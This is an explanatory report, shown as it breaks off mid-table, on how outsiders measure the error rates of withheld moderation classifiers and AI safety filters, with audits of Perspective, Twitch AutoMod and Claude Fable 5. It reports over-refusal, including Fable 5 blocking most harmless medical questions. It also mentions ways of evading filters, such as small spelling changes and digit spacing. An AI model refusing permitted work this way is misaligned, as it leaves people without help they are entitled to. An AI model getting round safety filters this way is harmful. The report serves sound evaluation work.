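- The threshold behind every error rate, with results at several other thresholds. If the service returns a yes-or-no flag, the card should give the rates for that flag.
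- The number of items behind each result and a margin of error, for every group as well as overall. If many items come from the same case or the same user, the number of cases or users is needed too.
- The checks for overlap between the training and test data, including whether they covered altered copies and how many items the developer removed. The developer should also disclose whether it used the test set to choose among candidate models. If ten equally good candidates each had an independent random error of about 2 points, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average.
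- The version of the classifier and the date of the test. OpenAI's guide lists the CSAM classifier under the name "omni-moderation-csam-latest", and names like this usually point to whichever version is current. If OpenAI replaces the model without updating the card, customers will be setting thresholds for one version from the error rates of another.

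## Testing by query: classification APIs and filters inside products

Unlike a model card, query access lets outsiders choose the test data. Anyone who can submit labelled items to a withheld classifier and record the results can measure its recall and false-positive rate. Some services make this easy by returning a score for every item. In many products, though, testers see only that an answer was blocked and have to work out what blocked it.

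### Running a test

A basic test has five steps:

1. Collect labelled items, harmful and harmless, that the developer is unlikely to have used for training.
2. Record the date, the exact name of the model, the settings and the service through which the queries go.
3. Submit each item in a new session, so that earlier items can't affect the result.
4. Save everything that comes back, including scores, flags, refusal messages and technical errors. A request that timed out is not a refusal.
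5. Count the errors at a threshold chosen beforehand, and calculate each error rate with a margin of error.

Many researchers use the Wilson interval for the margin of error. For a rate p measured on n items, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the false-positive rate of 5% has an interval from 3.8% to 6.6%. The recall of 80% has a wider interval, from 71% to 87%, because only 100 of the posts were harmful. The formula also works when a classifier makes no errors. After a perfect result on 100 items, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The interval accounts only for chance in which items ended up in the test, not for wrong labels or a classifier that gives different answers on different days.

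### Scores and blocked answers

If an API returns scores, a tester can count errors at every threshold and see whether a poor result comes from the classifier or from the chosen threshold. A filter inside a product runs at one threshold, set by the developer, and may be only one of several things that can stop an answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three: a classifier that stops the request, the model's own written refusal, and a filter that removes the finished answer. On one set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. An evaluator who attributed the combined 23.6% to the classifier would have overstated its block rate by more than a third.

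Written refusals are also hard to count automatically. When the same researchers searched for typical opening phrases, they got a refusal rate of 32.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% when whole answers were judged. The model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. The search undercounted refusals from Opus 5, which are worded more conversationally.

A filter can act without telling the user, in which case a tester records ordinary-looking answers and counts no blocks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against helping people develop advanced language models, and users at first could not see when it acted. After complaints, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

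### Five commercial moderation services

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They used four public collections of text: 50,000 long comments (Civil Comments), 14,000 short posts (HateXplain), 33,000 posts chosen mainly for stereotypes and other implicit hate (SBIC), and 7,800 mostly machine-written examples of implicit hate (ToxiGen). About half the items in each collection were hateful.

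Each service has its own categories of harm, so the researchers picked the ones closest to each collection's definition and took the highest score. Perspective accepted one query per second, so 50,000 comments would take about 14 hours. Three of the five providers did not disclose the date of their model. The researchers ran the main tests in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, and got consistent results.

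These were the error rates on two of the collections:

| Service | False-positive rate, Civil Comments | Miss rate, Civil Comments | False-positive rate, SBIC | Miss rate, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

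All five services missed a larger share of the implicit hate in SBIC than of the mostly explicit hate in Civil Comments. Google missed the least hate in both collections, but only because it flagged half or more of the harmless text. Amazon had the best balance between missed hate and false flags. But if its error rates on Civil Comments held on a site where 0.7% of posts are hateful, about 12 of every 13 flags would be wrong.

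The scores helped explain some of the errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful examples and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But its AUC was 0.83, so it usually gave hateful text a higher score than harmless text, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful examples. A tester who saw only yes-or-no answers could not have told whether the threshold was too high or the classifier didn't recognise implicit hate.

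Two tests of the same service can also disagree widely. Perspective missed 20.6% of the hateful posts in HateXplain in this audit, but 87% in Ofcom's 2024 test, which used posts from the same collection. The two teams probably used different thresholds or different Perspective scores. An error rate from an API test therefore applies to one way of using the service, and a platform that uses it differently needs its own test.

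The errors affected some groups more than others. The services tended to flag harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. In the worst case, Google flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 examples about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of those it flagged were harmless. The services often missed hate against disabled people and implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. Microsoft's service also tended to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

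Hartmann and colleagues investigated the cause in two ways, using only queries. They swapped the name of a group in otherwise identical neutral sentences, so any change in the score had to come from the name. They also estimated how much each word contributed to a score, which took two weeks of continuous requests for each of the two slowest services. The services often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to predict hate. The swapping test is especially convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's labels.

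The error rates are less certain. The providers may have trained on these public collections, in which case the services would do worse on new text. The results also predate OpenAI's current moderation model, which dates from September 2024, a month after the audit ended.

### Twitch's automatic moderation

Testing a filter on a social platform normally means posting hateful messages where other people can see them. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, looked at the 43 largest platforms for user posts and found only two, Reddit and Twitch, that offered both a private space for testing and advanced moderation tools. They chose Twitch, a live video site where streamers can turn on a chat filter called AutoMod.

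The researchers created streams that only they could watch. One bot posted messages, a second recorded which of them appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices about which messages it had held back and why. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent about 300,000 messages, including more than 107,000 comments from four research collections.

At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and flagged 16% of the harmless ones. It caught only 6% to 7% of the hateful comments in the two collections of implicit hate. Most of the missed comments contained no swear words, which suggested that AutoMod was mainly reacting to particular words. To check this, the researchers replaced the name of the group with a slur in 110 missed comments, and AutoMod then blocked all of them.

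The same reliance on words caused false alarms. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive terms in an empowering sense, so the researchers had a language model write harmless empowering or educational sentences built around 20 such terms. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. It was also easy to evade, as some small changes to spelling or punctuation reduced its recall on offensive terms from 100% to 4%.

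These are serious failures, but the comments came from research collections rather than real Twitch chats, so AutoMod's recall in everyday use may not be 22%. Some messages, most of them with slurs, also never appeared in the chat or in AutoMod's notices. Shukla and colleagues suspect that a separate, site-wide filter removed them first. More than half of the hateful examples about sex, sexuality and gender disappeared this way. A streamer's audience would not have seen these messages, so AutoMod's error rates differ from those of Twitch's moderation as a whole.

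Twitch also banned the researchers' bots repeatedly, probably because it took them for fraudulent accounts, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. The messages broke Twitch's terms of service, and whether the law protects testers who do this is a separate question.

### When a classifier changes without notice

A developer can replace a classifier behind an API at any time, and the people who query it may not find out. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how such changes affected studies that relied on Perspective.

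Pozzobon and colleagues started with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give the first half of each sentence to a language model as a prompt and use Perspective to score what the model writes next. The original scores for the prompts date from September 2020 or earlier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number that counted as toxic had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. The collection also included 25,000 full sentences chosen because they scored in the highest quarter of the toxicity scale. Only about 5,200 still scored that high.

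The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had ranked 37 models by the share of their output that Perspective counted as toxic, but it kept the scores from the day it added each model. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the text in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months. The results changed for 13 models and the ranks for 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same text.

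Studies of methods for making models less toxic had the same problem. Researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and scored only their own method afresh. If Perspective had become more lenient in the meantime, the new method would look better even if its output was just as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of one recent method, UDDIA, only months after a conference had accepted the paper describing it. UDDIA's main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Most of the older methods' scores fell too, but not by the same proportion, so UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the paper.

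Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that could explain such large differences, though Jigsaw had warned users that it could not notify them of every update. The team asked API providers to number their versions and announce changes, and asked researchers to publish the scored text with the date of scoring. Benchmarks like HELM should also keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the classifier has changed, and the older results need rescoring too.

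Anyone who relies on a withheld classifier could use a control set in the same way. A platform could submit the same few hundred old posts every week and compare the scores. It wouldn't need labels to detect a change, because an unchanged classifier should give the same text nearly the same score. It would need them to tell whether the classifier had got better or worse.

Once Perspective API closes at the end of December, even rescoring will be impossible. The API stopped accepting access requests after February 2026. Jigsaw says there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and it isn't helping users move to another service. Researchers have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets, which others can use to check some past results.

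### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

The fullest public record of outsiders testing a filter inside a product concerns biology questions put to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's system card (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use, with extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

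The safeguards include classifiers that check each request. When they flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older, less capable model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Through the API, a flagged request returns a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this difference affected evaluators' first attempts to measure the model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when the older model answered the blocked questions and at 56% when refusals counted as failures. In Anthropic's coding tool, evaluators had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered.

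The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test because Anthropic keeps every prompt for 30 days. Testing by query reveals the questions to the developer, so a secret test may not stay secret.

Anthropic withdrew the model in June and restored access through the API on 1 July. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, then gave it eight sets of medical questions. They wanted to know how well it answered, but they counted refusals separately from wrong answers. These are the six sets in which it refused any questions:

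| Question set | Content | Refused | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | American medical licensing exams | 222 of 1,273 | 17.4% | 15.5% to 19.6% |
| PubMedQA | Findings of research papers | 200 of 1,000 | 20.0% | 17.6% to 22.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 305 of 2,450 | 12.4% | 11.2% to 13.8% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with images | 32 of 400 | 8.0% | 5.7% to 11.1% |
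| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 71 of 171 | 41.5% | 34.4% to 49.0% |
| RareBench | Rare diseases, from symptoms | 1,115 of 1,122 | 99.4% | 98.7% to 99.7% |

The researchers gave the same questions to two earlier Claude models and to GPT-5, and all three refused 0.4% or less of each text set, so these were not questions that AI companies generally block. The questions weren't especially hard either. Fable 5 did not correctly answer 258 MedQA questions, mostly because it refused, and all three other models got 215 of those right. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the MedQA questions it did answer.

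In MedQA, 92% of the refused questions came from the part of the exam on basic science, compared with 45% of the answered ones. The refusals in RareBench followed no such pattern. The researchers suspected their prompt, which cast the model as a clinical decision system, so they asked the 1,115 refused questions again in neutral words. The model still refused 1,011 of them. The refusal rate in this second run seems to have ranged from 49% to almost 100% across RareBench's collections. The collection with the highest rate contained many severe inherited disorders of childhood. But the diagnosis alone didn't determine whether the model refused. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome from the same collection, it answered two and refused one.

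### Was the classifier responsible?

Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier had caused the refusals. According to Anthropic's documents, flagged requests would go to an older model, but the API listed Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refusals. The refused questions also looked nothing like the dangerous research described in the documents, and the refusal rates were far higher than Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions.

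Neither reason looks strong now. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, explains that API customers get fallbacks only if they set them up. The under-5% figure covered sessions on every subject, so it could easily be true even if the classifier blocked most biology questions. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

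The form of the refusals is also consistent with blocking by the classifier. Of the 305 refusals in the text part of MedXpertQA, 266 were empty and 39 contained a good deal of medical reasoning. Anthropic's help page describes blocks before an answer begins and partway through. The classifier was therefore probably responsible for most of the refusals. But this conclusion depends on what Anthropic has published, and more queries alone could not have established it.

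### The 85% reduction

People who used Fable 5 for ordinary work also reported that harmless requests set off the filter and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier on 7 August. The company had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

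The announcement doesn't say how many fallbacks there were before, or whether Anthropic counted them on real traffic or on a test set. More importantly, a fallback is not the same as a false alarm, because some fallbacks correctly block a dangerous request. Suppose that the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were for dangerous requests. Both of these outcomes are an 85% reduction:

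| | Old classifier | New classifier, no extra misses | New classifier, many extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| False alarms | 900 | 50 | 110 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 100 | 100 | 40 |

In the last column, the classifier lets through 60 dangerous requests that it used to block. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use (having both good and bad uses) content, but it gives no miss rate for either version.

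The change also reached customers at different times. Anthropic updated its own apps and API on 6 August, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. For a while, two people querying a model with the same name could therefore be subject to different classifiers.

### Later tests

Repeating the July questions would show how much the refusal rate has changed. If refusals had fallen by 85% everywhere, the rate would now be about 2.6% on MedQA and 15% on RareBench, but there is no reason to expect the same fall on both. A sample of 200 MedQA questions would be enough to detect a change of that size, since the old classifier would block about 35 of them and the new one about 5. Nobody appears to have published such a test in the four months since the update.

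Other studies give only weak evidence on whether the update worked. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which appeared in August, tested Fable 5 on 610 conversations about mental health. The model refused three, all on diseases such as Alzheimer's. It is unclear whether that test came before or after the update, and a low refusal rate on a different set of questions doesn't show that the update worked. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested Fable 5 on Australian clinical policy in July, when the old classifier was still running, and only four of the model's replies were unusable.

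*DISCERN* (2026), a September test of scientific work, shows where blocks remained common. Fable 5 refused every task in 12 of 32 groups and none in 16. It refused all ten tasks in one group about proteins, which fits Anthropic's statement that molecular design is still off limits. It was no more likely to refuse harder tasks than easy ones.

Results for one version don't carry over to the next, either. Two studies from the autumn counted blocks for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on tasks that had nothing to do with biology:

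| Test | Task | Blocked, Fable 5 | Blocked, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GlobeBench* | Simulating software, games and other environments in text | 80.2% | 40.9% |
| *EnigmaForge* | Solving puzzles hidden in stories | 34.3% | 97.5% |

The newer version blocked half as much in *GlobeBench* (2026) and almost three times as much in *EnigmaForge* (2026). Either kind of test alone would have given a misleading picture of how the filters had changed.

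The GlobeBench refusals came with a message that gave the reason, which was cybersecurity in more than 99% of cases. With such messages, testers no longer have to guess which filter acted, as Okonkwo and colleagues had to in July, but the filter's decisions are no easier to understand. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) sent prompts containing 40 digits to Fable 5.1. The cybersecurity filter blocked 44% of the requests when there were spaces between the digits and none when there weren't. The same study's follow-up tests in November produced no refusals. Anthropic may have changed the filter without notice, or the follow-up prompts may have been less likely to trigger it. To rule out the second explanation, a retest has to use exactly the same text, including the spaces.

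### Why misses are harder to measure

All of these tests of Fable 5 used harmless questions, which work well for measuring false alarms because every block is an error. To measure misses, a tester needs requests that the filter should block.

Testing by query is feasible for hate speech because large public collections exist and one more hateful comment in a private test does little damage. The audits of the moderation APIs and of Twitch could therefore report both false positives and false negatives. For biological weapons, someone with expert knowledge has to write the dangerous questions and keep them secure, and each time the filter fails, the tester receives an answer that may be dangerous. For child abuse images, most testers could not lawfully hold the test items, let alone submit them.

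The developer may also mistake the test for an attack. Anthropic charges API customers for biology requests that it blocks before any answer begins, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An honest tester who sends thousands of dangerous-looking questions is charged too and could lose the account.

If a product's classifier misses a dangerous request but the model refuses it, a tester who sees only refusals will wrongly conclude that the classifier caught it. The tester learns how often the whole product fails, which matters most to the public, but not how much of the protection comes from the classifier.

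Some researchers have built test sets with these problems in mind. *BioTIER* (2026) has one set of biology prompts that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. On one theme with 12 prompts to refuse, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 6 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 answered all 12. Sonnet 4.6 also wrongly refused 33 prompts from the set it should answer. An evaluator who used only one set could have made Sonnet 4.6 look too lax or too strict, depending on the set.

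A safer method is to use stand-ins for the dangerous material. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences, and its data show how often each model refused to take part:

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

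Counting every refusal of a toxin stand-in as correct gives Opus 4.8 a recall of 71% and a false-positive rate of 18%. But the models were asked to find toxins, so a refusal could also be a failure to help with a safety check. A filter may also react differently to a stand-in than to a real toxin, and measuring the difference would require the real toxin.

Until someone also measures how much harmful content a filter misses, a developer can improve its results on the public tests by loosening the filter, and a filter that blocked nothing would get a perfect score on MedQA and RareBench.

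## Shared test sets

The evaluators who queried Claude Fable 5 mostly chose different questions, which makes their results hard to compare. A shared test set avoids this problem because everyone scores their classifier on the same labelled items. A developer can publish such a set and still withhold its classifier, as OpenAI did in 2022.

### OpenAI's 2022 test set

Markov, Zhang and colleagues described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). They released 1,680 labelled texts for testing and kept the model behind an API. They also tested the classifier on real user traffic, but could not share those texts for privacy and legal reasons. The public set instead contains text written by language models and text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

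This substitution matters because OpenAI's traffic differed greatly from public text. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on public and synthetic examples and tested it on real traffic. Its area under the precision-recall curve for self-harm was 0.09, rising to 0.62 when they added 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic to the training data. A score on the public set may therefore be a poor guide to how the classifier performs on what users send.

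Researchers still use the set to compare guardrails. In *GLiGuard* (May 2026), Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues tested seven downloadable classifiers on it and got F1 scores from 68.8 to 81.0. The seven did not include OpenAI's own classifier, although anyone can query it for free. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) used the set to test a classifier from the games company Roblox.

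Some labels in the set are missing. The accompanying notes, OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), define eight categories of harm and define a missing label as an unknown answer. An evaluator who reads missing labels as "harmless" would count some correct flags as false alarms.

### Choosing and labelling the items

Harmful items are rare in real traffic, so a small random sample contains too few of them. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 0.09% of texts involved self-harm, so a random set of 1,680 would contain one or two. To find more examples for training, Markov and colleagues combined random texts, texts that their current classifier scored as probably harmful, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This raised the share of self-harm texts to 1.85%, or about 31 in 1,680.

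A test set collected this way would overstate the recall of the classifier used to collect it, because harmful texts that the classifier confidently labels safe could enter only through the random part of the sample.

Annotators also need written definitions that cover exceptions. Under OpenAI's definitions, quoting hate speech to comment on it is not hateful, and sex education does not count as sexual content. Staff met regularly to review cases where annotators and auditors disagreed, then added examples to the instructions.

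To check the annotators' work, auditors relabelled, for each category, ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. A random sample would have been of little use because nearly all of its texts would have been harmless.

Annotators sometimes disagree even with good instructions. The usual solution is a majority vote, but this can hide a minority's view. If one of three annotators belongs to the group that a coded insult targets, and only that person recognises it, the majority will label the insult harmless and a classifier that catches it will be marked wrong. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. Publishing every annotator's label would let evaluators report results separately for disputed items.

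A stricter rule is to accept a label only if all labelers agree. Mo and colleagues applied it to their three language models, whose labels had to match on both whether there was harm and what kind.

### Harmless items that look harmful

A test set also needs harmless items that resemble harmful ones. Without them, a classifier can get a high score by flagging anything suspicious. *Poly-Guard* (2025) criticises several popular test sets, including one called HarmBench, for consisting mainly of openly harmful requests. It considers OpenAI's set more complex. The difference is visible in the results that Zaratiana and colleagues report (F1 scores on users' prompts):

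| Classifier | OpenAI's set | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard | 81.0 | 98.5 | 75.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 80.5 | 84.4 | 57.3 |
| PolyGuard | 74.1 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| LlamaGuard4 | 73.5 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| WildGuard | 72.1 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| GLiGuard | 69.0 | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

The two best classifiers on OpenAI's set are the two worst on HarmBench, and the worst on OpenAI's set is the best on HarmBench. An experiment with GLiGuard suggests why. Adding two rules that could only change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe" raised its HarmBench score from 95.8 to 99.3, but lowered its score on OpenAI's set from 73.0 to 66.9 because the rules caused more false alarms on borderline prompts. A developer that published only a HarmBench score could therefore make an overcautious classifier look excellent.

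### HateCheck and testing one function at a time

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides a test set for finding which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong, which an overall score does not show. It has 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each testing one function, such as recognising a threat or a misspelled insult. The researchers chose the functions from earlier studies and from interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen groups contain hateful texts, and 11 contain harmless texts that differ from hateful ones as little as possible.

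For example, "I hate immigrants" is paired with "I love immigrants". A classifier that judges only by the word "immigrants" gives both texts the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right. Random guessing would get each text right half the time, but both texts in a pair right only a quarter of the time.

Five annotators checked every text. The researchers removed 22 texts on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other text made from the same templates. This makes the remaining labels unusually reliable but the test easier than real moderation, where many cases are disputed. The researchers had already left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

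They then used the set on two withheld commercial classifiers, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, through their APIs. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Function | Correct verdict | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Positive statements about a group | Harmless | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
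| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful texts | Hateful | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless texts | Harmless | 48.2% | 86.6% |

Perspective recognised most hate but flagged 128 of the 133 texts with negated hate. At the 50% threshold used, it would therefore often have flagged comments from people arguing against hate speech. SiftNinja scored well on harmless texts only because it rarely flagged anything. These results date from December 2020 and January 2021, so they apply to old versions.

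HateCheck is more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving strengths. A classifier that passes all 29 tests could still fail on slang, images or posts that depend on an earlier message. The test set also provides less evidence than its number of texts suggests, because most of them came from templates. For example, the 133 texts with negated hate are probably 19 sentences, each written once for each of seven groups.

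*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 27 functions in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It dropped reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used the 36,582 texts from Multilingual HateCheck to test ChatGPT as a hate-speech classifier. XSTest, which Röttger also helped to create, applies the idea of contrasting cases to chatbots by mixing harmful requests with safe ones that an overcautious model might refuse.

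### When two policies disagree

A low score on a shared test can mean that the classifier follows different rules, even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose that two platforms label the same 1,000 posts. Platform A counts 200 as harmful. Platform B counts the same 200 and another 100, perhaps because it also forbids insults against individuals. The two policies disagree on 10% of the posts. A classifier that follows its own platform's policy perfectly gets these results under the other platform's labels:

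| Classifier | Test labels | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for A | B | 90% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect for B | A | 90% | 100% | 67% | 12.5% |

A mediocre classifier trained on B's policy could score 92% on B's labels and outrank a classifier that follows A's policy perfectly. A score of 97% on B's labels would be suspicious if the vendor says its classifier follows A's policy. The classifier can't be following A's policy closely, and it may have learned B's labels from the test.

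OpenAI's 2022 results show a similar pattern. Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective, whose developer, Jigsaw, had published its own test set. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Test set | Category | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's | Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Jigsaw's | Insult | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Jigsaw's | Threat | 0.75 | 0.61 |
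| TweetEval | Hate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Stormfront | Hate | 0.88 | 0.91 |

OpenAI's classifier won every comparison on its own set, and Perspective won four of five on Jigsaw's. The researchers said this was no surprise. The test sets in the last two rows are more informative because neither company made them. OpenAI's classifier did better on both, but by a smaller margin than on its own set.

Researchers who relabel public data often change many of the labels. *Protect* (2025) used a language model to relabel 48,218 items from public safety datasets, with people checking samples, and 20.9% of the labels changed. Some of the old labels were probably wrong, while others were right under a different policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that datasets also differ in what they label. Some label only the request, and others label the request and answer together, so a harmful question with a polite refusal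 can be labeled harmful in one set and safe in another.

A platform can reduce this problem by relabelling a few hundred test items under its own policy before it compares vendors, but only because the items are public.

### What a public set shows about a withheld classifier

Public test items let readers see what a developer counted as harmful, look for wrong labels and compare classifiers on the same examples. But if the classifier is withheld, outsiders need query access to check the developer's figures. Otherwise they have to trust them. Checking OpenAI's figures would take only 1,680 queries.

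In its June 2026 document on the current moderation model, OpenAI links to the 2022 set as its test data and reports results for 13 categories, but the public labels cover only eight. The results for the other five, including advice on committing crimes, must depend on labels that OpenAI has not published with the set, so outsiders cannot use it to check them. The tests also date from September 2024.

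For the eight shared categories, the new results can be set beside those from 2022:

| Category | Area, 2022 model | Area, 2024 model | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 0.61 | 0.82 | Broader |
| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.83 | Reworded |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.88 | Broader |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.76 | 0.87 | Same |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.84 | Same |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.79 | Nearly the same |
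| Threatening hate | 0.73 | 0.71 | Nearly the same |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.95 | Same |

The three largest gains are in the three categories whose definitions changed most. The violence category, for instance, used to cover content that promotes or glorifies violence, and now includes content that merely depicts it. If OpenAI relabelled the texts under the broader definitions, more of them would count as harmful, which by itself tends to raise the area under the precision-recall curve. The newer model may also be much better. Outsiders could separate the two explanations by scoring the newer model against the original labels.

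Outsiders who can only query a classifier cannot be sure whether it trained on the test items, because they cannot search its training set. Markov and colleagues, for example, mention that their training data included texts from the HateCheck test set, and that their model had begun to treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. A good HateCheck score for that model would have been weak evidence of how well it handled unfamiliar text. Outsiders know about this overlap only because OpenAI disclosed it.

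### Ageing and replacement

A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. Its language becomes outdated, developers train on it, and classifiers eventually get nearly everything right. In the comparison by Zaratiana and colleagues, six of the seven classifiers scored above 97 on SimpleSafetyTests and five did on HarmBench. These saturated tests can still identify a weak classifier but can't rank the good ones. OpenAI's older set is far from saturated, though disagreement about its labels may be one reason scores aren't higher.

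New kinds of content can also make a test incomplete. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain dangerous instructions even if the final answer is a refusal. In August, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a test set for this in *TRACE*. They gave 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to four models and kept 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote and had to quote the passage that justified the label. If no model in the majority quoted a passage that actually appeared in the text, people took over the labelling.

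The researchers tested 18 guardrails, and 14 did best on prompts, less well on final answers and worst on reasoning. WildGuard's F1 score was 86 on prompts and 60 on reasoning. Even the best guardrail scored below 15 out of 100 at identifying the passages that made a text unsafe.

TRACE fills a gap in coverage, but it doesn't solve the other problems of ageing test sets. Its prompts come from two older public collections, so some guardrails may have trained on them. The unsafe prompts come from one collection and the safe ones from ordinary conversations in the other, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising which collection a prompt came from. This may help explain the higher scores on prompts. Developers can also train on TRACE itself, since it is public.

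Replacing old test items with new ones reduces contamination but makes scores harder to compare over time. If a classifier scores 85 on last year's items and 78 on this year's, the new items may be harder. Evaluators can check this by running several unchanged classifiers on both sets. For a withheld classifier, they need the developer to keep the old version available.

### Public and hidden prompts in AILuminate

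A hidden test set is harder to train on, but outsiders can't inspect its labels. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry association MLCommons, combines public and hidden items. It grades chatbots, not classifiers, by sending them prompts designed to produce harmful answers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 English prompts, divided at random into equal sets for practice and official tests, each with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of harm.

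MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official prompts confidential and has others in reserve to replace them. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Who judges the answers | Can developers publish the result as official? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | An open classifier, such as Llama Guard | No |
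| Offline practice | 12,000 | An open classifier | No |
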